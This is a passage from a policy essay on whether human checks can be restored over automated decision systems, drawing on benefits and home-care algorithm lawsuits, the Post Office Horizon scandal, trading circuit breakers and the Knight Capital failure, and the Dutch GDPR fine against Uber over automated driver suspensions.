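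Most of the victims got nothing from the $20 million settlement. The state has acknowledged that the system accused about 40,000 people, but the lawyers' list of eligible claimants had only about 8,100 names, according to a news report republished by the AI Incident Database. Michigan law gave people six months to notify the state of a claim, and the courts counted from the day the state first took their money. Anyone who lost money before 9 March 2015 was too late. The settlement averages about $2,500 per eligible claimant before legal fees.

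### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

People accused by Michigan's software at least knew what they had to deny, but a person receiving home care may learn only that their hours have been cut. Arkansas's ARChoices programme pays for help with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. An algorithm began making that decision on 1 January 2016, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, lost 43% of his care, and Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, lost 22%. Neither person's condition had improved, and the state did not explain the cuts to them, as Legal Aid of Arkansas (2016) complained when it sued on their behalf.

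Legal Aid won in federal court that autumn because the state hadn't given people adequate notice of how it now determined their hours. The victory was limited, since a state can fix inadequate notice by writing better letters. In January 2017 seven clients therefore sued in state court, arguing that the algorithm was in effect a new rule and that the state had adopted it without the public consultation its own law required (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Seven Individuals With Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight*, 2017).

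The lawsuit revealed errors that no patient could have found alone. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) reports that the software mishandled cerebral palsy and so wrongly lowered hundreds of people's hours of care.

A judge quickly issued a temporary order protecting only the seven people who had sued. The other 8,000 or so remained subject to the algorithm until 14 May 2018, when Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using it until the state had properly adopted a rule. A week later Griffen had to repeat the order and told the department's lawyers to explain why the department shouldn't be held in contempt of court, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

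Griffen had ruled only on how the state adopted the algorithm, so the state was free to adopt another one, and did. The new system was technically simpler, but it classified 30% of the people in the programme as ineligible for any care, according to the lawyers' own account, *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. For many of them, the cuts took effect before they could appeal. That led to another federal lawsuit, which the state settled in 2023 for $460,000 and a promise to change its procedures, as Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) reports. Cancelling the first algorithm was not a reversal, because the nurses never got their discretion back.

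Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When the state cut many of those budgets, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho brought a class action, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, in 2012. The state refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. According to the ACLU of Idaho, the court blocked the cuts and made the state publish the formula, and an appeals court upheld this in 2015. National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that blocking the cuts restored about $30 million a year in assistance.

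Disclosure changed the case by letting experts examine how the state had built the formula. The state had thrown out two thirds of its records because of data errors and entries that made no sense, as the ACLU's lawyer explained in an interview with Stanley (2017). In March 2016 the court struck down the formula for violating due process, a problem that better letters couldn't fix.

The state then agreed to develop a new system with the people who depend on it, but ten years later it still hasn't produced a fair one. In 2023 a judge ruled against secrecy again, this time because the publisher of the state's assessment questionnaire didn't let people see the manual, even when they were appealing. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside official, to speed things up, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. In September 2025 the state was still presenting its process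 for choosing an assessment tool. The original budgets that the settlement guaranteed keep people's care going in the meantime, but they don't put anyone in charge of deciding what a person needs now.

The ruling in Idaho was stronger than the one in Arkansas, and Idaho residents fared better. But neither court ordered the agency to return the decision to a human, because the Constitution entitles people to notice, reasons and a rational method, not to a nurse's judgment. An agency can meet all of those requirements by restoring human review or by adopting another algorithm. In Robodebt and MiDAS, however, the law happened to require evidence about each individual, which the software couldn't supply, so people came back into the process.

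### The Post Office Horizon convictions

In 1999 Britain's Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon. It ran in thousands of branches, most of them managed by self-employed sub-postmasters who had to cover any losses. Bugs made Horizon report shortfalls that didn't exist. Sub-postmasters had been able to look for mistakes in a paper ledger, but in Horizon they could see the total but not how the software had produced it. The Post Office treated that total as proof that money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting, and the Post Office itself had prosecuted most of them.

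These victims were easy to identify. They had shops and criminal records, and local newspapers wrote about them, usually as thieves. But they were isolated. Post Office helpline staff told callers that nobody else was having problems. Few sub-postmasters knew otherwise until 2009, when the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published several of their stories and Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, brought them together in a campaign group. It was not until December 2019, after 555 people had brought a group lawsuit, that a High Court judge ruled that bugs could have caused the shortfalls.

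Many of the victims' court cases were also prosecutions in which they were the defendants. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. A defendant can challenge the presumption, but usually only with evidence from inside the system, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out. In these cases, the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled that evidence.

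How much the presumption contributed is open to dispute. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty, often to avoid prison, so no court tested the evidence against them. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose known bugs, but the Post Office didn't. The presumption also doesn't explain the civil cases, since English law introduced no similar presumption for them, according to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025). Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, still lost a civil case in 2007. The judge held that Castleton had to disprove accounts he had signed, and the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

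In both the civil and the criminal cases, the person accused had to show that the computer was wrong. Robodebt's letters put the same burden on people like Tom. In the Federal Court, however, the government needed evidence that Amato owed the money, and it had none. So the possibility of a court case helps victims only if the court makes the system's owner justify the output, because otherwise the court can enforce the error.

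The presumption that computer evidence is reliable remains in force. In March 2026 members of the House of Lords from several parties proposed to abolish it, so that courts would accept disputed computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. The minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, and the members withdrew their amendment (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). One of them, Lord Arbuthnot, accepted the minister's approach but complained that it would leave the "absurdity" in place.

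The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the matter on 1 May. Its members worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of making prosecutors prove in every case that a computer had worked (*Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026*, 2026). Their concern is reasonable because many routine prosecutions, such as those for driving offences, depend on computer evidence. But the Lords' amendment would have required proof only where someone could reasonably challenge the evidence. Arbuthnot also told the Lords, citing a letter from the minister, that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function.

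The committee approved a narrower set of changes, meant to help courts apply existing law on computer records, and sent them to ministers to discuss with the Lords. The changes don't appear in the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October.

The Post Office is opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran from floppy disks. One of the people convicted has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the victims, told the Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending the Horizon cases, as Parallel Parliament records.

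### Who can afford to sue?

No sub-postmaster could match that budget, and neither could Amato. At a hypothetical $300 an hour, her alleged debt would have paid for about nine hours of a lawyer's time. A Federal Court case takes far more than that, so nobody would have brought hers for financial reasons alone. Victoria Legal Aid represented Amato, and Legal Aid of Arkansas represented the Arkansas clients. The ACLU of Idaho has shared its case with several law firms working for free.

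Winners in American civil rights cases can recover their lawyers' fees from the state. This happened in Arkansas after the first federal ruling, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. But the fees come late. Four years into the Idaho case, the claimants' lawyers were still asking for an interim payment, according to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's 2016 opinion in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*. The 555 claimants in the Horizon lawsuit settled for £57.75 million, but their lawyers and funders took most of it, leaving each claimant roughly £20,000.

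The number of systems that courts examine depends partly on how many cases a few small organisations can handle at once. The National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services* describes another case now under way, which challenges an algorithm that cuts home care for people with developmental disabilities. Lawyers who have already fought such a case can reuse what they learned, but they have to win again in each state.

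People who want to sue a private company face additional obstacles. Amato, Bauserman and the claimants in Arkansas and Idaho all relied on duties that bind governments, such as due process. A worker or customer has to rely on more specific laws or on a contract, and the contract may keep them out of court. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator, usually in hearings closed to the public, and many clauses also forbid class actions. The US Supreme Court upheld these bans for consumers in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) and for employees in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018). *The growing use of mandatory arbitration* (Colvin, 2018) estimated that 56% of non-union employees in the American private sector, about 60 million people, had to take employment disputes to arbitration.

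Suppose a delivery company's software wrongly suspends 10,000 drivers for a week, and each loses $600. Their combined claim of $6 million would interest a law firm, but a single driver's claim is hardly worth filing. A driver who wins gets $600, the award doesn't bind the company in any other case, and the other 9,999 drivers may never hear about it. The company can pay the few who complain and leave the software as it is, much as the Australian government did when it lost in the tribunal.

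Lawyers have partly overcome arbitration clauses by filing thousands of individual claims at once, since the company often has to pay a fee for each. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers, at a cost of some $9.5 million in fees before anyone had heard any of the claims. That dispute was about whether the couriers were employees, not about software, and the tactic still requires thousands of people who know they have lost something. An arbitration clause doesn't bind a public regulator, which never signed the contract and can act without the victims' consent or their lawyers.

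## Can human checks be restored where machines act faster than people?

Securities regulators have that kind of power, and they can write one rule for every broker and exchange. Securities trading is private, competitive and extremely fast, so it is a good test of whether human checks can be restored only in slow-moving fields. A caseworker has weeks to phone Ana before her next payment, while a trading program can send thousands of orders in the time Ana takes to answer the phone.

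### The New York Stock Exchange's collar

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by almost 23%. Many people blamed program trading, in which computers help investors buy or sell a basket of shares at once. The New York Stock Exchange defines program trading as involving at least 15 stocks, according to Finextra's *NYSE drops curbs on program trading*. In response to the crash, the exchange wrote Rule 80A, known as the collar. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American markets regulator, approved it in April 1988.

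The collar restricted a kind of program trading called index arbitrage. A futures contract on the S&P 500 index rises and falls with the shares of 500 large companies, so the two prices should stay close. When the futures get cheaper than the shares, a computer can buy the futures, sell the shares and keep the difference. In a crash, this spreads the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

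At first, whenever the Dow had moved 50 points from the previous day's close, the collar kept index arbitrage orders out of the exchange's electronic order system, though brokers could still take them to the trading floor by hand. Later the exchange let the orders back into the system but limited their price. For example, if the market had fallen sharply and a share last traded at $40.00, down from $40.01, an index arbitrage program could sell it only for $40.01 or more, so its sales could not push the price down further. When the market rose sharply, a matching restriction applied to buying.

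The collar took effect 9 times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007). The exchange attributed the increase to more volatile markets, but another cause was the fixed threshold of 50 points, which was about 2.5% of the Dow in early 1988 and about 0.6% ten years later. A rule meant for panics had begun to apply on ordinary days. In 1999 the exchange raised the threshold to roughly 2%, and the collar took effect once in 2004 and 2005 combined.

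The exchange repealed the collar in October 2007, arguing that markets were as likely to turn around without it as with it, and that the rule covered only index arbitrage while traders had developed many other strategies. The SEC also had doubts about the rule, because index arbitrage keeps the two markets' prices in line and restricting it could drive them apart. The SEC waived the usual 30-day wait, so the 19-year-old restriction ended within a week of the exchange's filing.

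The exchange offered no data showing that the collar made no difference, and it earns fees from trading, so its view deserves some suspicion. Its point about other strategies is stronger, because a rule that names one technique becomes less effective as traders invent others.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points and briefly wiped out $1 trillion in market value, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. The staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, reconstructed what happened. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces their summary:

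- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, take many of the first ones.
- **2:41 to 2:44.** The high-frequency traders start selling too, and the price of the futures falls 3% in four minutes.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** They trade 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and end up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price falls another 1.7%.
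- **2:45:28.** The futures exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds. When trading resumes, the price steadies and then recovers.
- **2:45 to 3:00.** Buyers vanish from parts of the stock market. Some shares trade for a penny and others for $100,000, before most return to normal.

The company had set its program to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 20,000 contracts were traded in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency traders then raised the volume to 60,000 by passing contracts back and forth, it would sell 5,400. For an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual orders with algorithms that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the program sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

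In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every transaction in these futures and found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell, which suggests that their machines had not malfunctioned. These traders and the other short-term middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. A person who reviewed their orders one by one might have approved them all, because the harm came from how the orders combined.

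The five-second pause was itself automatic. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange's software stops trading when a chain of orders would move the price too far. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but nobody can buy or sell. Trading then restarts with an auction, as it does each morning.

In the stock market, many firms' own systems paused to give people time to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew altogether. Others traded by hand but could follow only some stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. The human checks worked as each firm had intended, and withdrawing was sensible for each one, but the checks made the crash worse. The withdrawals left sell orders to be filled at "stub quotes",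 placeholder prices such as one cent that nobody expects anyone to accept.

People also stepped in after the market closed. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60% away from their level at 2:40 p.m. They applied one cutoff to everyone, so a sale at a 55% discount was not cancelled.

The collar would have been in force that afternoon, since the main indices were already down more than 4% before the plunge. It might have slowed the spread of selling into shares, but it would also have discouraged arbitrageurs, who were among the few remaining buyers of futures.

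### Price limits and the Market Access Rule

The SEC did not bring the collar back. Hamilton (2010) notes that in May 2010 its staff expected the exchanges to propose circuit breakers for individual stocks. The SEC approved them on 10 June. If the price of an S&P 500 stock moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. From 2013 the exchanges replaced these circuit breakers with "limit up–limit down" bands, which prevent trades too far from a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company whose shares have averaged $40, the band for most of the day is 5% either way, or $38 to $42. If the price is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses.

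Unlike the collar, these limits apply to every order, whether a person or a machine sends it. CME Group (2010), whose futures exchange had paused trading for five seconds, urged regulators to require similar pauses in all markets. According to Deeth Williams Wall's *SEC Issues Flash Crash Report*, some observers doubted that even a five-minute pause would be enough, because trading algorithms were so sophisticated and the world's markets so closely connected.

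In November 2010 the SEC also adopted the Market Access Rule, which it had proposed before the crash. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Software applies the limits that people choose, because no employee could read every order before it reaches the exchange.

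### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had been subject to the Market Access Rule for about a year when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the rest. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg.

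At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about a "Power Peg disabled" error. It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading began, the eighth server started filling customers' orders repeatedly. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not show the limit or block orders that exceeded it, and its figures lagged behind the trading.

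Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. By about 10:15, when Knight stopped the orders, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades. Knight held $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million, or about $170,000 a second.

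Knight's staff could see that something was wrong and had the authority to disconnect the router, but they had no procedure for deciding when to do it. An automatic limit would have been much faster. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working $2 million limit would have stopped the router almost at once, and even a $100 million limit would have stopped it in about 40 seconds.

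Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* notes that this was the first time the SEC had enforced the Market Access Rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had lost, so the loss itself was surely the greater deterrent for other brokers. Knight's compliance department had concluded in 2011 that the firm met the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

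### Europe's kill switch

The EU's rules require more human involvement. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), in force since January 2018, requires a person chosen by senior management to authorise each trading algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially updates it. The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor the algorithm live while it trades, and alerts must reach them within five seconds. The firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. If an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the system must shut down until a designated employee turns it back on.

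If Knight had received an alert after five seconds and someone had stopped the router a minute later, the firm would have lost about $11 million at its average rate of loss, instead of $460 million. This assumes that someone would have been willing to stop the router within a minute.

People still review exceptional orders before the firm sends them. If the firm's automatic limits block an order that it still wants to send, its risk managers must check the order and a designated person must authorise it.

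A mistake at Citigroup in London showed how weak human approval can be. On 2 May 2022 a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the trader dismissed a pop-up of warnings without having to read them all. The rest of the order went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled it. Share prices fell suddenly, most of all in the Nordic countries.

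The EU's markets regulator followed up with a review of firms' controls and then with guidance, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), published in February 2026. It isn't binding, but it tells national supervisors what to expect of firms:

- Traders should not be able to override a "hard block" on their own, even with a colleague's consent. The firm's risk and compliance staff must first be involved in changing the limit.
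- A firm can't escape the rules by having a trader approve orders, because an algorithm still chose the price, the timing or the quantity.
- Firms should allow for the risks of AI that generates trading signals, since other software often acts on those signals without human intervention.

The first of these protects an automatic limit from human override, the opposite of what critics want for Australia's aged care assessments. The difference makes sense because assessors have met the applicant and have information the tool lacks, whereas a trader who has just mistyped an order is badly placed to judge whether the block is a mistake.

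ESMA also notes that the AI Act does not currently class AI trading as high-risk, so the Act's human oversight requirements for high-risk systems don't cover it. In April 2025 ESMA sent the European Commission revised standards for exchanges' circuit breakers. PostTrade 360's *ESMA finalises MiFIR standards on volume cap, SIs and circuit breakers* describes them as more detailed guidance on how to set the breakers. Britain kept the 2017 rules after leaving the EU. In August 2025 its financial regulator, the FCA, published *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, which checked firms' compliance with those rules but did not replace them.

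### Is stop power enough?

Regulators restored the power to stop trading and added automatic limits, but they did not restore human review of ordinary trades before execution. They could hardly have done so without giving up high-speed trading.

One can reasonably call this a restoration of human control. The power to stop a system is a human check, and firms have long controlled their human traders in much the same way. A bank sets a trader's limit, watches the total, and can send the trader home, but no manager approves each purchase. On this view, regulators asked firms to supervise software about as closely as they had supervised people.

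But those human traders were a check. A trader who saw a large company's shares offered for a penny would have suspected an error. An automatic limit catches only the problems that somebody anticipated and could express as a number. The order that set off the Flash Crash was deliberate, and it might have passed any limit on its size. A price band alone is not a human check, because it stops trades without anyone intervening.

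The second view fits the American rules better, since they mainly require automatic limits. Europe's rules partly restore human checks by putting named people in charge of watching each algorithm and stopping it. That may be enough for trading, where losses are in money and exchanges can cancel the worst trades the same day. Limits also work unusually well in trading because problems show up immediately in a price or a position, whereas a wrongful benefit cut looks the same as a rightful one in a benefits office's data until someone phones the employer.

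A benefits office could still borrow the idea by having its software pause after 50 cuts in a day until a caseworker has examined a sample of them. Ana might still lose her €360, but the same error would be less likely to affect 1,000 people.

### How much harm comes before a reversal?

Speed also raises the cost of waiting for an outside authority to act. A simple estimate is:

H = n × e × T

Here H is the number of wrong decisions before the reversal, n is the number of decisions per day, e is the share that are wrong, and T is the number of days until the reversal.

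Suppose a benefits system makes 500 decisions a day and gets 4% of them wrong, or 20 a day. If a reversal takes 1,000 days, which is between MiDAS's 22 months and Robodebt's more than three years, the system makes 20,000 wrong decisions. A faster system that makes 5 million decisions a day and gets only 0.01% wrong makes 500 errors a day, or 500,000 over the same period. Its error rate is 400 times lower, but it does 25 times as much damage if each error is equally harmful. To keep the total to 20,000, someone would have to stop the faster system after 40 days.

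The formula assumes that errors occur at a steady rate, but Knight's did not. The faulty function went unused for years and then did all its damage in 45 minutes, too quickly for a court order to limit it. For sudden failures like that, the check has to be in place beforehand.

People can discover failures sooner when a system is fast. Everyone in the market saw the Flash Crash, the exchanges had a record of every trade, and the SEC approved the first new circuit breakers five weeks later. Knight noticed its losses within minutes and had a strong reason to stop them because it was losing its own money. By contrast, Robodebt's errors looked like savings to the government. When decisions are made slowly, people have time to examine each one, but they won't necessarily discover a problem sooner.

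Court cases are also harder when the product keeps changing. Suppose a company releases a new version of its software every six months, as AI developers often do, and a case about version 1 takes four years. By the time the judge rules, customers are using version 9. The company can say that it fixed the problem long ago, and the claimants may need new evidence to show that it didn't.

The ruling is still useful if it concerns something that all nine versions do. The Robodebt judgment is an example, since no new version of the software could have made averages sufficient evidence. A ruling about a particular defect, or about how an agency adopted a particular algorithm, becomes obsolete more easily, as happened when Arkansas replaced its home care algorithm with another.

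The EU's trading rules address this by requiring a person to approve every substantial update. Smaller updates don't trigger this requirement, but ESMA warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. It advises firms to consider retesting whenever they retrain a machine-learning component.

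## Can regulators restore human checks on firms that compete with each other?

The Market Access Rule applied to every broker with direct access to an exchange, so no broker could undercut the others by doing without the controls. To see why that matters, suppose two taxi apps, A and B, compete in the same city, and each employs people to examine the evidence before the app suspends a driver. The table gives each firm's yearly profit in millions of euros, depending on which firms keep this check.

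| | B keeps the check | B drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the check** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 13 |
| **A drops the check** | A earns 13, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If B keeps the check, A can raise its profit from 10 to 13 by dropping it, because A saves on staff, lowers its fares and takes passengers from B. If B drops the check, A also does better by dropping it, earning 8 instead of 6. B faces the same choice, so both drop the check and earn 8 each. That is less than they started with, because competition forces them to pass their savings on to passengers, while drivers whom the software wrongly suspended have left the trade and customers wait longer for a car. A law that makes both firms keep the check returns them to 10 each, but one that binds only A leaves A with 6 and B with 13.

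The firms could also gain when both drop the check. If suspended drivers are easy to replace, each firm might earn 11 instead of 8, and the drivers would bear the loss. Firms that expect to earn 8 should welcome a rule that binds everyone, while firms that expect to earn 11 should lobby against it. An industry's opposition to such a rule is therefore some evidence that it expects to gain from dropping the check, though firms may also object because the rule is badly drafted.

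### When does breaking the rule pay?

A rule removes the disadvantage only if each firm expects its rivals to obey. A firm that cares only about money will keep the check if:

G < p × s × F ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here G is what the firm would gain by dropping the check, p is the chance that a regulator catches and fines it, and F is the fine. The firm expects to still owe a share s of the fine after an appeal, t is the number of years until it pays, and r is the yearly rate at which it discounts future money.

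In the table, a firm that drops the check alone gains €3 million a year. Over four years, at a discount rate of 10%, that is worth about €10 million today. Suppose the firm has a 30% chance of a €120 million fine and expects an appeal to halve it. The expected penalty before discounting is 0.3 × 0.5 × €120 million = €18 million. If the firm pays eight years after it dropped the check, the penalty is worth only €8.4 million today, so breaking the law is profitable. If it pays after four years, the penalty is worth €12.3 million today, so the firm does better by obeying.

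Weak enforcement also hurts firms that would rather comply. If A obeys and B doesn't, A earns 6, the same as if the law applied only to A. The formula leaves out bad publicity, claims for damages and managers who obey the law because it is the law. These all make compliance more likely.

### How Uber's software suspended drivers

Uber competes with other taxi apps for passengers and drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, its software monitored how drivers in Europe drove and how customers rated them. The software temporarily suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete, and drivers earned nothing through Uber while suspended. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary suspension and, if they persisted, a permanent one, according to the official summary of the Dutch data protection authority's decision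 in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

The relevant law is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that it prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. Exceptions apply in some cases, such as when the person has consented or the decision is necessary for a contract, but the organisation must still let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human reconsider it. Article 22 therefore generally requires human involvement before a serious decision, or human review after a complaint where an exception applies. Many scholars had expected the article to remain unused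 in practice.

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of Uber drivers, who eventually numbered 171. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority took over the case under a GDPR procedure that lets one country's regulator act for the whole EU.

### What counts as human involvement?

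While the authorities investigated, other drivers went to court in Amsterdam over permanent dismissals for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff made the final decision to dismiss them. The courts reached three different results in just over two years.

The drivers won the first judgment, which Zwenneblog (2022) dates to 24 February 2021. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court found Uber had dismissed them by automated means alone and gave it a week to restore their accounts. But Uber had not appeared in court, so nobody had tested the drivers' account of how it made its decisions. Uber said it had been unaware of the case, according to the IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says*.

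In March 2021, in a case brought by four other drivers, Uber did appear and won. It said that two members of its risk team had to agree before it dismissed anyone. The drivers didn't contest this, and under Dutch civil procedure a court treats an uncontested statement as proven. The judge concluded that humans had made the decisions.

The drivers appealed, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined those humans' work more closely. Under Uber's internal rules, the team had to consider facts beyond the software's warning. But for three of the four drivers, Uber could not explain how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the driver, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, Uber had not shown that the team's work in Kraków was much more than a symbolic act. The court ruled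 that the three dismissals broke Article 22. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview with that driver first.

The appeal court treated an interview as enough to make human involvement plausible, even though an interviewer can ignore the answers. It did not ask how long the reviewers had spent or how often they disagreed with the software. But the ruling put the burden of proof on the company. As in Robodebt, the system's owner lost because it could not produce evidence that only it could have.

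The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified telling the drivers nothing about how it had reached its decisions. Six months later, the court found that Uber had still not complied and ordered the company to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each additional day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### The €825 million fine

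The Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026. The decision covers the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and both kinds of suspension for low ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French authority CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these cases, so there was no need to establish whether a reviewer in Kraków was paying attention. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that "these decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (quoted in Rijo, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

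Uber is appealing. It says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent suspension, though the second claim contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That is about one in a thousand if Uber had roughly 120,000 European drivers, the figure the Dutch authority gave in *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, its announcement of an earlier fine.

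Uber has a point about proportion, since the fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of those 126 drivers. But that count covers only one year and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud, who may be a much larger group. The authority has not published a total, and it did not base the fine on the number of drivers. The GDPR caps fines at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion, and the fine was a little under half of that.

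Basing the fine on recent turnover also greatly reduces the deterrence lost to delay, at least with companies that are growing as fast as Uber was. In the formula, a delayed fine deters less because the firm discounts it. If the firm's turnover grows by 10% a year and the fine grows with it, the growth cancels a discount rate of 10%.

The effect of appeals is harder to estimate. The same French complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in December 2023 and €290 million in July 2024, for other breaches. Rijo reports that Uber's earlier Dutch fines remain unresolved. Sterling notes that appeals often reduce or overturn large European fines after several years. If Uber expects the same here, it expects to pay well below €825 million.

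Uber had stopped the practice by the time of the fine, and the authority agrees that the violations have ended. The company says that the authority "examined historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that it now provides human reviews and a chance to appeal (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly 1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026)). The fine itself therefore can't have restored the human check, though the threat of one may have. Uber had known for some time that it faced legal trouble. Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million* reports that the Dutch authority began investigating Uber's data transfers in April 2021, after receiving the French complaint. The Amsterdam lawsuits were under way, and in December 2021 the European Commission proposed the directive that now requires humans to decide such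 suspensions.

Uber changed its policy about four years after the conduct began, and the timing makes this a plausible case of reversal by threat. But Uber could have had its own reasons for the change. It is also unclear whether people made these decisions before 2018. If they didn't, Uber added a check that its drivers had never had.

Uber probably faced only mild competitive pressure to avoid human reviews. If a reviewer had spent an hour on each of the 126 drivers at €50 an hour, the check would have cost €6,300 a year. Even 50,000 half-hour reviews of suspected fraud would have cost €1.25 million, less than 0.003% of Uber's 2025 turnover. The greater drawback may be that a driver who really is cheating can continue until someone looks at the case. A rival that skipped the reviews would still have gained little, so Uber's case is better evidence of whether regulators can impose checks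 on a private company than of whether they can overcome a strong incentive to avoid them.

### Health insurance denials

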